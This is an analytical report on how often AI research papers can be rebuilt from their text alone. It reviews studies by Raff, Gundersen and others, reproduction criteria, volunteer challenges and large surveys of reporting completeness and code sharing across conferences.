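# Which areas of AI research can be reproduced from the paper alone? Reinforcement learning, vision and language compared

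## What does it mean to reproduce an AI paper from the paper alone?

Most research in artificial intelligence (AI) is experimental. Researchers propose a method, write a program to carry it out, measure how well the program does some task, and publish the scores in a paper, typically about ten pages long with appendices. Reproducing the paper means doing the experiment again, independently, to see whether the results hold. Some authors make this easier by releasing artefacts such as source code, data or the trained model. Others release little or nothing, so a reader checking their results has to write the program from the paper's description. How well that works may depend on the subfield, since experiments in reinforcement learning, computer vision and language research are rather different.

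### Three kinds of experiment

Nearly all of these experiments involve training a model, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Training repeatedly runs the model on some examples, measures its error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The researcher chooses the hyperparameters, which are the settings that training does not learn. They include the number of layers in the model, the batch size (how many examples the program handles at a time) and the learning rate, which Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines as a multiplier on the size of each weight adjustment. Training also involves chance, because the weights usually start at random values and the examples arrive in shuffled order. A seed is the number that starts these random choices. Changing the seed gives a different trained model and usually a different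 score, and the spread of scores over repeated runs is called the run-to-run variance.

In a simple vision experiment, a researcher trains a model on one part of a collection of labeled images (the training set) and scores it on another part held back until the end (the test set). The simplest score is accuracy, the share of test images that the model labels correctly. Many groups use the same collections. A shared task with fixed data and a fixed scoring method is called a benchmark. In MNIST, an old and famous benchmark, the model must identify handwritten digits.

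In the typical language study described in *QRA++* (Belz, 2025), researchers build some new systems, choose existing ones for comparison and evaluate them all in the same way. They may train a system on text or only prompt an existing model, which means giving it written instructions without changing its weights. The score can come from an automatic metric such as BLEU, which compares the wording of a machine translation with that of a human one, or from people who rate the output or mark its errors. When people do the scoring, they become part of the experiment. Belz lists 22 properties that should match before anyone expects two evaluations to agree, and half of them, such as the raters' expertise and the exact question they are asked, apply only to human evaluation.

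In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial rather than from a fixed collection of examples. It acts in an environment, usually a simulator such as a game or a maze, and learns from the rewards it collects. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) point out in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* that the agent thus generates its own training data, whose quality depends on what it learned before. The usual split into training and test sets is different or missing. In their maze example, the agent earns a reward of 1 at the goal, discounted by 1% for each step, so an agent that gets there in 15 to 17 steps scores about 0.85. Thirty agents that started from the same algorithm learned at very different speeds. How fast an agent appears to learn also depends on when the researcher stops it. If each agent gets a fixed number of attempts, one that wandered for 9,999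 steps on its first attempt can look like a fast learner on its second. Giving each agent a fixed number of steps instead removes that advantage.

In current AI research, "agent" also means a model that plans, writes and runs code over many steps to complete a task. Such agents now try to reproduce papers. They are called "AI agents" below wherever the two meanings could be confused.

### From rerunning code to rebuilding from text

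How much work a reproduction takes depends first on what the authors released. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to look for the code, data and weights behind a sample of papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Of the 687 papers the agent could fully verify, 33% came with all three, so a reader would only have to run the authors' code. Another 44% were missing the weights, so the reader would have to train the model again with the authors' code. Another 13% had public data but no code, so the reader would have to implement the method from the paper. The remaining tenth either had a blocked artefact or contained no experiment. These figures cover one conference, and people checked only some of the agent's classifications.

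Each step from rerunning to retraining to rebuilding adds ways to fail. A rerun with everything supplied can still fail because of software versions or hardware. Retraining adds randomness, and rebuilding can also fail because the paper left something out or the reader misunderstood it. But success at a later step is also stronger evidence. In *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, Gundersen (2020) argues that running the same code on the same data validates a hypothesis only for that code and data, whereas a new implementation shows that the result did not depend on one particular program. So a rebuild can be worth doing even when the code is public, and a reader can always attempt one by not looking at the code.

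A reader who rebuilds a vision paper "from the paper alone" still downloads the benchmark's images, and one who rebuilds a reinforcement learning paper still needs the simulator. Gundersen's scheme sorts reproductions by the documentation they rely on: R1 uses text only, R2 text and code, R3 text and data, and R4 all three. Most rebuilds on public benchmarks are therefore R3 rather than R1. The scheme has no separate category for trained weights, so rerunning a trained model and retraining it both fall under R4.

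### Rival definitions

Researchers use "reproduce" and "replicate" in different ways. Gundersen defines reproducibility as the ability of independent investigators to reach the same conclusions from an experiment by following the documentation that the original investigators shared, and does not distinguish reproducing from replicating. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the professional society whose badges mark papers that others have checked, does distinguish them. Under ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), a result is "reproduced" if another team obtains it with the authors' own artefacts, and "replicated" if the other team uses artefacts that it developed independently. Until May 2020 ACM used the two words the other way round, so the meaning of a badge depends on its date.

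*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), on the NeurIPS 2019 reproducibility programme, uses "replicable" only for work on different data and calls a result "robust" if it holds with new code on the same data. Writing new code from a paper and testing it on the original benchmark therefore has at least three names.

| Usage | Another team runs the authors' code on the same data | Another team writes new code for the same data |
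| --- | --- | --- |
| ACM, since May 2020 | reproduced | replicated |
| ACM, earlier | replicated | reproduced |
| *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* | reproducible | robust |
| Gundersen | reproducible (R4) | reproducible (R3) |

Attempts to standardize the terminology have had limited success. In *Reproducibility of Machine Learning*, Albertoni, Colantonio and colleagues (2023) recommend using "reproducibility" to mean repeating work with the original data and set-up. They describe ACM's current usage as inconsistent with theirs, although the two definitions seem very similar.

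In practice, researchers use "reproducible" even more broadly. In *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by “Reproducible”?*, Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) reviewed 101 papers published since 2017 that described themselves as being about repeatability, reproducibility or replicability, and sorted them by main concern. The largest group, 19.8%, asked how to decide which of several models is better. Another 16.8% asked whether a different team can get the results with the original code and data, and 15.8% whether a different team can get them with different code or data. The rest concerned the incentives for rigour (13.9%), authors repeating their own results (12.9%), keeping a system working over the years (12.9%), the quality of data labels (4.0%), and whether a method carries over to new data (4.0%). So only about one in six of these papers is about anything like rebuilding a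 result. Raff and colleagues call that topic highly understudied and attribute this to the labour involved. The main large effort they cite is Raff's own earlier attempt to reimplement 255 papers.

Reproduction from the paper alone, or a rebuild, means recreating a study's method and results from its text, figures and appendices, without the authors' code. A rerun means running the authors' released code. This report applies these terms according to what researchers did, even where they used other words for their work.

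### What counts as success

Suppose a short paper compares a convolutional network, which scans an image for local patterns, with a plainer "dense" network on the 10,000 test images of MNIST. It reports error rates of 1.0% for the convolutional network and 1.6% for the dense one, and concludes that the convolutional network is significantly better. A reader rebuilds both from the text and gets 1.5% and 1.6%. *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and Coakley, 2022) works through a similar example.

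Whether the reader has reproduced the paper depends on the test. If the test is the same number within a tolerance (how close the new result must come to the old one), the answer depends on whether the result is written as accuracy or as an error rate. The convolutional network's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 98.5%, a relative difference of about half a percent, which would satisfy even a strict tolerance of 1%, but its error rate is 50% too high. The rebuild reproduces the ranking, since the convolutional network still comes first, but not the conclusion. The original gap was 60 images, and chance in which images are in the test set would typically shift it by about 16. The new gap is 10 images, which is no evidence of a difference. A second reader might get error rates of 3.0% and 5.0%, both about three times too high, and still confirm the ranking and the conclusion.

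The second reader would be right under Gundersen's framework, which has three degrees of reproducibility. An experiment is outcome reproducible if the new run gives the same raw output, here the same label for every test image. It is analysis reproducible if the output differs but the same analysis leads to the same conclusion, and interpretation reproducible if even a different analysis, such as another measure of performance, leads to that conclusion. Readers usually can't check the strictest degree, outcome reproducibility, because they need the original output to compare with, and Gundersen and Kjensmo found in 2018 that only 4% of AI studies shared it.

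Other researchers judge a reproduction by whether its numbers match the paper's. *RECLAIM* sets one target per paper before any AI agent starts, using the configuration that needs the fewest resources but still supports the central claim. For one vision paper, the target is 79.42% accuracy on EuroSAT, a benchmark of satellite images, and the agent's result must fall within the stated tolerance. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) splits 20 papers into 2,190 separate claims, and checks numerical claims at tolerances of 1%, 5% and 10% and qualitative ones with a yes or no. In that study, 76.6% of numerical claims and 79.8% of qualitative ones held up.

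Belz would rather measure the degree of agreement than pass a verdict, and matches the measure to the kind of result. For single scores it is a coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, with corrections for small samples:

CV* = (1 + 1/(4n)) × s* / |m|

Here n is the number of scores, m their mean and s* the corrected standard deviation; Belz reports the result as a percentage. With only two scores, the result is almost exactly their difference divided by their mean. For the first reader's convolutional network, this is 0.5% using accuracies and 40% using error rates, so results can be compared across studies only if they all express the score the same way. Belz compares sets of scores by correlation, labels by the agreement statistics normally used for human annotators, and findings by the proportion of pairs of systems that come out in the same order. *Finding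 Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) uses a stricter criterion for rankings, requiring every statistically significant difference between systems in one study to reappear in the ordering of the next.

None of these criteria is obviously the right one. Exact equality is too much to ask, at least in language research, where *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (2021) cites a survey in which 14% of 513 pairs of original and repeated scores were identical. Reaching the same conclusion is closer to what readers care about, but the 2021 paper also warns that people often disagree on whether two results support the same conclusion. Part of the difficulty is that AI papers rarely say what they set out to test. Gundersen's essay for the OECD, *Improving reproducibility of artificial intelligence research to increase trust and productivity*, cites a finding that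 5% of papers at top AI conferences explicitly stated a hypothesis. In *Automated Reproducibility Has a Problem Statement Problem* (2026), Snelleman, Lawrence and colleagues had a language model infer the hypotheses of 20 papers. When the papers' authors saw these hypotheses, they reworded about two thirds of them, mostly lightly. A reproduction rate therefore means little unless its criterion is known, and rates with different criteria are hard to compare.

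### Complete reports and results that hold

Reporting completeness is how much of the information needed to repeat an experiment appears in the paper. Readers can measure it from the text, for instance with the reporting checklists that conferences now give authors. Whether the result can be reproduced is a separate question, and answering it requires repeating the experiment. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction between studies that are reproducible in principle, because the authors described and shared enough, and studies whose results actually prove reproducible.

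A complete report can still describe a result that fails to reproduce. Gundersen and colleagues cite an extreme case in which 16 identical training runs of one model gave test accuracies from 9% to 99%. If an author publishes the best of several runs, most readers will not get the same number, even if the paper lists every hyperparameter.

A result can also be reproducible but misleading. Semmelrock and colleagues discuss data leakage, where a model is trained on information it should not have. For example, the training set may contain duplicates of test images, or a model may "predict" high blood pressure from the fact that a patient takes drugs for it. A faithful reproduction would repeat the mistake and get the same impressive score. Raff and colleagues give another example from metric learning, where models learn to judge how similar two items are. Papers in that field had changed several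 things at once relative to older methods, including the type of layers and the training procedure, and so credited their new idea with gains that came partly from the other changes.

Completeness is also a matter of degree. Gundersen doubts that anyone can write down everything a fairly complex experiment requires, so anyone rebuilding one nearly always has to guess at some implementation details, the choices in the code that a paper may leave out and that can change the result. Many guesses will be harmless, but it is hard to know in advance which. Even with MNIST, whose makers found each digit's centre of mass and then shifted the digit to the middle of the image, Gundersen notes that it is not obvious the results would hold if those two steps were swapped.

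## How often do people succeed in rebuilding a paper, and does the topic matter?

The largest count of how often rebuilds succeed comes from one person's attempts, reported in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019). Raff tried to implement 255 machine learning papers from 1984 to 2017 without looking at the authors' code, and succeeded with 162 (63.5%).

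### One reader, 255 papers

Most of the attempts were for JSAT, a machine learning library Raff was writing. Raff kept notes on each paper, at first just to make later bugs easier to fix, and these notes made the study possible. Every paper proposed at least one new algorithm, which Raff first tried to implement between 2012 and 2017. The study leaves out papers whose released code Raff saw before succeeding, and papers by coworkers or close friends, whose writing might have been unusually easy for Raff to follow.

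Raff counted a paper as reproduced if his code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. The test depended on the claim. For a reported 700-fold speed-up, a 300-fold one was enough because it has the same order of magnitude. If a paper ranked its algorithm against others, at least 90% of the rankings had to agree. As a last resort, Raff accepted numbers within 10% of the published ones, and he compared output such as generated images by eye. So the 63.5% mostly measures whether a paper's claims held up, and a reader who wanted the same numbers would presumably have succeeded less often.

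Some of the rebuilds also drew on help from outside the paper. Raff emailed questions about 50 papers to their authors, and 22 of the 162 successes came after a reply. If none of those 22 would have worked without the reply, the success rate from the paper alone falls to 140 of 255, or 55%. Raff also had lecture notes and similar material for some of the best-known algorithms.

### What the successes had in common

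Raff recorded 26 features of each paper and tested separately whether each one was related to success. Ten were related: the paper's topic, readability, stated hyperparameters, the computing power needed, author replies, the difficulty of the algorithm, the style of any pseudocode, the balance of theory and experiment, and the numbers of tables and equations per page.

Readability had the strongest relationship with success. Raff reproduced all 45 papers with "excellent" readability but only 14 of the 75 with "low" readability. He defined readability by how many times he had to read the paper before the implementation seemed complete (once for "excellent", six or more times for "low"). Someone who is stuck will go back to the paper, so this feature partly measures how the attempt went. It would be hard to score a paper this way without trying to implement it.

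Hyperparameters give clearer evidence, because Raff could check in the text whether a paper stated them. Raff reproduced 138 of the 192 papers that stated their hyperparameters or how the authors chose them (72%), and 21 of the 55 that did not (38%). Raff also reproduced 66 of 80 mainly experimental papers, but only 31 of 84 mainly theoretical ones. Raff tried ten papers that needed a computer cluster and reproduced none, despite having access to one. Neither the year of publication nor whether the authors had released code made a significant difference.

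Reproduction rates differed most by whether authors answered Raff's emails. Raff reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied and 1 of the 24 whose authors did not. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* points out that the replies may not explain all of this 80-percentage-point gap, because authors who knew their results would hold may have been more willing to help. These 50 papers were also not typical. Raff reproduced 46% of them, compared with 68% of the 205 papers whose authors received no email, which suggests that Raff mostly wrote to authors when something had already gone wrong.

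### Does the topic matter?

Raff assigned each paper one main topic. Success rates differ by topic more than expected by chance (p = 0.0007, so if topic were irrelevant, differences this large would occur about 7 times in 10,000). The table shows some of the 26 topics.

| Main topic | Reproduced | Rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep learning | 27 of 28 | 96% | 82–99% |
| Search and retrieval | 17 of 22 | 77% | 57–90% |
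| Natural language processing | 3 of 4 | 75% | 30–95% |
| Clustering | 14 of 24 | 58% | 39–76% |
| Kernel methods | 20 of 36 | 56% | 40–70% |
| Linear models | 6 of 14 | 43% | 21–67% |
| Bayesian methods | 0 of 6 | 0% | 0–39% |
| Fairness | 0 of 4 | 0% | 0–49% |
| The other 18 topics | 75 of 117 | 64% | 55–72% |
| All papers | 162 of 255 | 63.5% | 57–69% |

The last column, which is not in Raff's paper, shows how much a count this small can tell us. It uses Wilson's formula, which for x successes in n attempts gives the limits

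(x + z²/2 ± z√(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²), with z = 1.96.

The interval is roughly the range of true success rates that would make the observed count unsurprising. For 3 successes in 4 attempts it runs from 30% to 95%, so Raff's four language papers are consistent with language research being much harder or much easier to rebuild than average. The real uncertainty is larger, because the interval assumes that the papers are a random sample of their topic, and they were not.

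Deep learning stands out, as even the bottom of its interval is above the overall success rate. Without it, Raff's success rate is 135 of 227, or 59%. Bayesian methods also stand out, with an unusually low success rate. Fairness is less clear, because at the overall failure rate of 36.5%, four failures in a row would happen about once in 56 tries, and one such run among 26 topics is not very surprising. These three topics account for more than half of the test statistic behind Raff's p-value. The same test on the other 23 gives a chi-squared value of 22.8, when chance alone would give about 22. That comparison is a little unfair, since removing the most extreme topics makes the rest look more alike. The p-value is also approximate, because the chi-squared test works poorly when expected counts are small, and they are below five in 33 of the 52 cells of Raff's table.

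It is also unclear whether deep learning papers did well because of their topic. Raff reproduced 24 of the 29 papers that needed a graphics processor (GPU), and many of these were probably deep learning papers. Raff suspects that software frameworks such as PyTorch, which handle much of the difficult programming, made the GPU papers easier to reproduce. Deep learning papers may also have been more experimental than the rest. Raff tested each feature separately, so the published results are not enough to separate these explanations.

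The table can't support a comparison of reinforcement learning, vision and language, because natural language processing is the only one of the three with its own row. Vision papers could be under deep learning, classification or several other headings, and so could reinforcement learning papers, if the table includes any. So "27 of 28" is not a success rate for vision, and it doesn't show whether training an agent in a simulator is harder to reproduce than training an image classifier.

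Raff advises against extrapolating from the results by topic, because one person cannot be an expert in every topic. In *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning* (2020), an essay for the online magazine The Gradient, Raff adds that Bayesian and fairness research are probably not irreproducible, and treats the overall success rate as a lower bound, since specialists might succeed where Raff failed. This is plausible, but familiarity can't fully explain the differences between topics. Raff's success rates were below average for kernel methods and linear models, which were among Raff's long-standing interests.

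Raff also chose the papers, partly for their use to the library and partly out of personal interest. In NeurIPS's published reviews of Raff's paper (2019), one of the three reviewers called this biased sample the study's main weakness. Another found the definition of success vague and wondered how anyone could have reimplemented 255 papers, which "appears as an enormous labor effort". The paper's final version spells out the criteria, but only Raff applied them, so we can't know whether a second reader would have classified the attempts the same way.

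### How long a rebuild takes

A reviewer's question about how long each rebuild took prompted a follow-up, *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (Raff, 2020). It treats a failed attempt as a paper that has not been reproduced yet. One rebuild took Raff four and a half years, on and off, and someone who gave up sooner would have recorded a failure. Medical researchers use survival analysis in the same way for patients who are still alive when a study ends.

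The start dates came from Raff's notes and the end dates from the history of the library's code. This gave times for 90 of the 162 successes. The median was 53.5 days, but the average was 218.8 because a few took years. These are calendar days, including any time Raff spent on other things. Raff had no times for the 93 failures and assigned each of them the average. Using the median instead gave similar results.

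The basic model is

h(t | x) = h₀(t) × exp(β·x)

where h(t | x) is the chance of finishing on day t for a paper with features x that is still unfinished, h₀(t) is a baseline that all papers share, and the coefficients β give the effect of each feature. "Excellent" readability has a coefficient of 1.49, which multiplies the daily chance of success by exp(1.49), or about 4.5. "Low" readability multiplies it by 0.27. Given how Raff defined readability, it would be strange if papers that needed six readings did not take longer.

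Publication year had no relationship with success in the first study. In the follow-up, a more flexible model built from decision trees indicated that papers have taken longer to reproduce since 2005, which Raff reads as some support for claims of a reproducibility crisis. This evidence is weak because the simpler model showed no effect of year.

The follow-up doesn't change the findings on topic, because its models include neither topic nor author replies. It also had to drop the 72 successes without dates. If many of the deep learning rebuilds happened outside the library, the sample may have lost a large share of the papers on that topic, which had the highest success rate.

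### The same question with a 40-hour limit

Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, left less room for personal taste in choosing papers by taking the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. Eight of the 30 needed new data or special hardware, so the team did not attempt them. Seven of the remaining 22 had public code and data, which the team used. The other 15 had only public data, so the team wrote its own code from the paper. The team did not contact authors and spent at most 40 hours on each paper.

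The study counted each method on each data set as a separate experiment. A paper was a success if every completed experiment gave results identical to the original's or led to the same conclusion, and a partial success if only some did. Of the seven papers with code and data, five succeeded, one partly succeeded and one failed. Of the 15 with data only, one succeeded, four partly succeeded, five failed and five gave no result.

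Counting partial successes, people rebuilt 6 of 7 papers with code (86%) and 5 of 15 without (33%). The Wilson intervals overlap (49% to 97% and 15% to 58%), and an exact test gives about a 6% probability of a gap this large by chance. The contrast is clearer for full successes alone, with 5 of 7 against 1 of 15 and a probability of about 0.4% on the same test. Having the code probably helps, but the size of the advantage is very uncertain.

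The 33% is the figure to compare with Raff's 63.5%, since both describe rebuilds without the authors' code. Even 33% is generous, because it includes four partial successes. One of these papers, on an optimization algorithm, had 68 experiments. The team completed about eight of them, and only about one agreed with the paper. None of the four reached the 75% agreement that Raff required, even counting only the experiments the team completed, though one came close with 34 of 46. By something like Raff's standard, the team rebuilt one paper out of 15.

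Much of the gap must come from a lack of time. The team ran out of time on 12 of the 22 papers and finished every experiment on only three. A week of work is short when Raff's typical success was spread over almost two months. Gundersen and colleagues also suggest that the gap arose because their sample covers many more topics than Raff's, which leaned towards statistical methods, and because Raff had years of practice. They seem right to me about the difference in topics, but Raff's data offer little support for an effect of practice, since his success rate did not change with the year of the attempt.

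The team logged 69 problems of 20 kinds. The most common was an ambiguous description of the implementation, in 12 papers, but this did little to distinguish the papers the team could reproduce from those it couldn't. Problems with data were more closely tied to failure. In five papers the data set online did not match the one in the paper, and in four the authors did not explain how they had divided the data for training and testing. The team failed to reproduce any of these papers. It did reproduce about two thirds of the six papers that left out hyperparameters or other settings. This is at odds with Raff's result, though six papers are too few to overturn a finding based on 255.

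The study also concludes, less convincingly, that poorly documented code does little harm as long as authors share it. Nearly all the code problems could only occur in papers that had shared code, and most of those papers were reproducible anyway. The supporting statistical model uses 20 features for 22 papers, and no papers were held back to test it, so its 91% accuracy means very little.

Gundersen and colleagues don't break down their results by subfield, but the papers' titles suggest a rough grouping. At least eight of the 22 papers are about images or video. Attempts to reproduce these succeeded for three of the four with code and none of the four without. Three papers on swarm algorithms, which search for the best solution to a mathematical problem, also had no code, but the team partly reproduced all three. Researchers usually test such algorithms on standard mathematical functions,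 so there is no data set that could differ from the original. Only one paper is clearly about language. It describes a 2014 method for representing sentences and documents as lists of numbers, and the team got no result within 40 hours. The best-known reinforcement learning paper of the 30, on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, was among the eight that the team did not attempt.

### What volunteers add

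Many more people have taken part in the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which Joelle Pineau launched in 2018. Volunteers pick a recent conference paper, test its claims and write a report. They signed up to test 173 NeurIPS 2019 papers, about 12% of those accepted, and 84 reports went to review, according to *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*. The challenge has since become an official track of NeurIPS 2026.

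The organizers have never published an overall success rate because they did not think most of the reports were suited to one, and NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* still says that a paper is never simply reproducible or not. *CORE-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for AI agents that rerun published code, includes an analysis of 44 papers from the 2022 challenge. The code and data were fully available for 28 of them, and volunteers fully reproduced 18 of those (64%, with an interval of 46% to 79%). This is almost the same as Raff's rate, but it measures something different because the volunteers could run the authors' code.

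The reports are more useful as accounts of what made the work easy or hard. In *Laying foundations to quantify the "Effort of Reproducibility"*, Akella, Koop and Alhoori (2023) read 70 reports from the 2020 and 2021 challenges. Volunteers most often said that available code made their work easy and that missing algorithm steps or architecture details made it hard. But Akella and colleagues class all 70 as successful reproductions, so their sample cannot show which of these difficulties cause failure.

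The challenge covers conferences in vision, language and general machine learning, but its success rates are hard to compare across subfields because volunteers choose the papers. *ML Reproducibility Challenge 2022* (Sinha, Bleeker and colleagues, 2023) reports that volunteers that year chose most often from CVPR, a vision conference, and least often from ACL, a language conference. Most were students doing a course project, who need a paper they can finish in a term on the computers they have. If students interested in reinforcement learning pick only small experiments while those interested in vision can download the code, their success rates will differ for reasons largely unrelated to how well the papers in either subfield are written.

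A single course can also change the mix of topics. *Reproducibility as a Mechanism for Teaching Fairness, Accountability, Confidentiality, and Transparency* (2021) describes one at the University of Amsterdam whose students wrote 9 of the 23 reports that the challenge accepted in 2020–21. Reviewers then filter the reports further. They rejected some of the Amsterdam reports for covering only a fraction of the original work and others for offering no new insight, a reason that could exclude a plain confirmation as easily as a failure. When someone claims a paper and never submits a report, nobody knows whether the paper was impossible to reproduce or the student was too busy. A 2026 effort on Hugging Face, in which volunteers use AI agents to reproduce ICML conference papers, also lets participants choose which papers to attempt.

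A fair comparison would draw papers at random from each subfield and give every attempt the same time limit and test of success. It would need about 80 papers from each subfield to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 60% and 80%, whereas Raff's largest topic had 36.

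## How completely do papers in different subfields report their experiments?

Reading a paper is much quicker than reproducing its experiments, so surveys of reporting completeness can cover far more papers than reproduction studies can. Two surveys from 2026 each used language models to read more than 50,000 papers. They show fairly well how reporting has changed at the large conferences, but only roughly how it differs between reinforcement learning, vision and language.

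### 400 papers scored by hand

For *State of the Art* (2018), Gundersen and Kjensmo read 400 papers from the 2013 and 2016 meetings of IJCAI and the 2014 and 2016 meetings of AAAI, two conferences that cover all of AI. They recorded 20 variables for each paper. Sixteen were yes-or-no questions about what the authors had documented: five about the method, four about the data and seven about the experiment. The other four described the paper, for instance whether any of its authors worked in industry.

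A paper's overall score is

score = (M + D + E) / 3

where M is the share of method items that the authors documented, and D and E are the same for data and experiment. Suppose the authors state their problem and give pseudocode (2 of 5), share their training and test data (2 of 4) and describe their experimental set-up (1 of 7). Their score is (0.40 + 0.50 + 0.14) / 3, or about 0.35. That is well above average, as the 325 empirical papers had a mean score of 0.24. No paper had every item. The mean rose from 0.21 in 2013–14 to 0.27 in 2016, mostly because authors documented their experiments better.

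These scores are probably too pessimistic for someone who wants to rebuild a paper. Gundersen and Kjensmo counted six of the sixteen items only if the paper stated them explicitly. A paper that obviously addressed a problem scored zero on the item for stating the problem unless it had wording such as "to address this problem". This rule made the scoring faster and more objective, but it applied to four of the five method items, and a reader could write the program without any of those four. The fifth, pseudocode (an outline of the algorithm in code-like steps), is much more useful. The scores are too generous in another respect, because Gundersen and Kjensmo gave credit for describing the experimental set-up without checking that the description was detailed enough to follow.

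### 56,800 papers read by a language model

In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of survey. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash the text of 56,800 papers, covering the main programmes of AAAI, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI and NeurIPS from 2014 to 2024. The model answered a list of questions about each paper and had to support each answer with a quotation. Feeding in the text cost an estimated $222.

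The analysis uses seven items from the older list, some of them redefined: a link to code, public data, how the authors split the data, pseudocode, hardware, software with version numbers, and the experimental set-up, including hyperparameters. Coakley and colleagues dropped items on which the model performed poorly and items that were very rare in the 400 older papers, such as sharing the raw results. Dropping the rarest items makes the new figures look better than the 2018 scores even where reporting didn't change.

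Among the 52,328 empirical papers, the share documenting at least five of the seven items rose from 8% in 2014 to 43% in 2024. Over the same period, the share giving a link to code rose from 13% to 69%, and the share using public data rose from 68% to 91%. In 2024, 1.7% of papers documented all seven items.

Most of this progress is in releasing work, which is of little use to someone working from the paper alone. The share of papers with pseudocode fell by about 0.7 percentage points a year until 2018 and then rose by 0.5 a year, so it probably ended close to where it began. The share describing the experimental set-up rose by about 1.2 points a year, compared with 4 to 6 for the share linking to code.

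Even the small improvement in describing set-ups is uncertain, because the model labelled this item least accurately. Coakley and colleagues checked the model by labelling 160 randomly chosen papers by hand. Their published error rates imply that the model marked 131 of these papers as describing the set-up, while the human readers marked 101. The model was much more accurate on links to code, marking 81 papers against the readers' 74. If it overcounted these links at the same rate across all the papers, the true share linking to code in 2024 was nearer 63% than 69%.

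### Where the 64% estimate comes from

Coakley and colleagues also estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. They did not try to reproduce any papers. They took two success rates from Gundersen and colleagues, the study with the 40-hour limit, and weighted them by how many papers shared what:

estimate = 0.86 × (share with code and public data) + 0.33 × (share with public data only)

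In 2024, 64% of papers shared both code and data, and 27% shared only data. At reproduction rates of 86% and 33% respectively, the reproducible papers in these two groups would make up 64% of all papers (0.86 × 64% + 0.33 × 27%). In 2014, the two groups made up 11% and 57% of papers, so the same rates give 28%.

Both rates count partial successes and are based on few papers (7 with code and 15 without). The table shows how much this affects the estimate, using the Wilson intervals given earlier.

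| Rates used (with code, without code) | 2014 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full and partial successes (86%, 33%) | 28% | 64% |
| Full successes only (71%, 7%) | 12% | 48% |
| Bottom of both intervals (49%, 15%) | 14% | 35% |
| Top of both intervals (97%, 58%) | 44% | 78% |

The level is therefore very uncertain, as Coakley and colleagues acknowledge, but we can be more confident that it rose. If the success rates for papers with and without code stayed constant over the decade, the estimate rises as long as the rate with code is at least 0.6 times the rate without it, and it would be surprising if it were lower.

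It is less clear that the rates apply to these papers. They come from 22 papers, none newer than 2016, of which only one is clearly about language and apparently none is about reinforcement learning. The formula also gives papers without public data a success rate of zero, although Coakley and colleagues describe them as excluded. Excluding them changes the estimates to 42% for 2014 and 70% for 2024, a noticeably smaller rise. This could matter for reinforcement learning, depending on how the model classified papers that use a simulator and no data set.

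The estimate is mostly about papers with code, so its closeness to Raff's 63.5% is a coincidence. It assumes a 33% success rate for papers without code in every year, however well they describe their method, and uses only two of the seven items. It therefore can't show whether papers have become easier to reproduce from the text.

### Did the checklists help?

NeurIPS introduced a reporting checklist in 2019, followed by AAAI and IJCAI in 2021 and ICML in 2023. Since 2022, ICLR has only invited authors to add a reproducibility statement. To test whether these changes mattered, Coakley and colleagues took each of the seven items at each of the five conferences and fitted one trend line before the change and one after. Only 15 of the 35 trends became steeper, whereas most should have if checklists sped up the improvement. If each trend were equally likely to become steeper or flatter, 15 or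 more would become steeper 84% of the time, so there is no sign of a general effect.

The exception is hardware, where the trend became steeper at all five conferences. At NeurIPS it went from 0.8 to 11.7 percentage points a year, and the checklist, which includes a question about hardware, is a plausible cause there. Knowing the hardware helps readers judge whether they have the resources to repeat an experiment, but it is probably not what most rebuilds lack. Gundersen and colleagues did not find it important for reproduction, though with only 22 papers they could easily have missed an effect.

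The test is weak, so it doesn't rule out a moderate benefit. It gives the huge change in hardware reporting at NeurIPS the same weight as a tiny change elsewhere. At AAAI, links to code grew by 4.47 points a year before the checklist and 4.42 after, and the test counts this slight slowdown against checklists. ICML had only two years of data after its change. Many authors also submit to several of these conferences, so habits they learned from the NeurIPS checklist in 2019 would have raised the pre-checklist trends at the others. NeurIPS has the longest record with a checklist, and five of its seven trends became steeper, compared with 10 of 28 elsewhere.

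### What is in the repositories

Because a link in a paper may lead to an empty page, Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) checked the repositories themselves in *Position*, which mainly argues that conferences should check experiment logs and metrics. They downloaded 55,377 papers accepted between 2021 and 2025 by ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and two vision conferences, CVPR and ICCV. They used a small language model to pick the link most likely to lead to the authors' own code. A program then tried to download the repository, and the model checked the files for training code, test code and trained weights. They refined their instructions to the model until its answers matched those of human readers on 100 papers, and they think the remaining errors slightly overstate how much authors share.

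Each figure in the table is a count from their appendix divided by the number of accepted papers. The figures in brackets are for the previous meeting, which was in 2023 for ICCV and 2024 for the others.

| Conference | Papers in 2025 | Training or test code | Training code | Trained weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVPR (vision) | 2,872 | 44% (46%) | 39% (43%) | 26% (29%) |
| ICCV (vision) | 2,701 | 41% (48%) | 35% (46%) | 25% (30%) |
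| ICLR (general) | 3,827 | 51% (52%) | 45% (49%) | 22% (22%) |
| ICML (general) | 3,339 | 44% (44%) | 39% (40%) | 16% (16%) |
| NeurIPS (general) | 5,290 | 49% (51%) | 36% (47%) | 17% (21%) |

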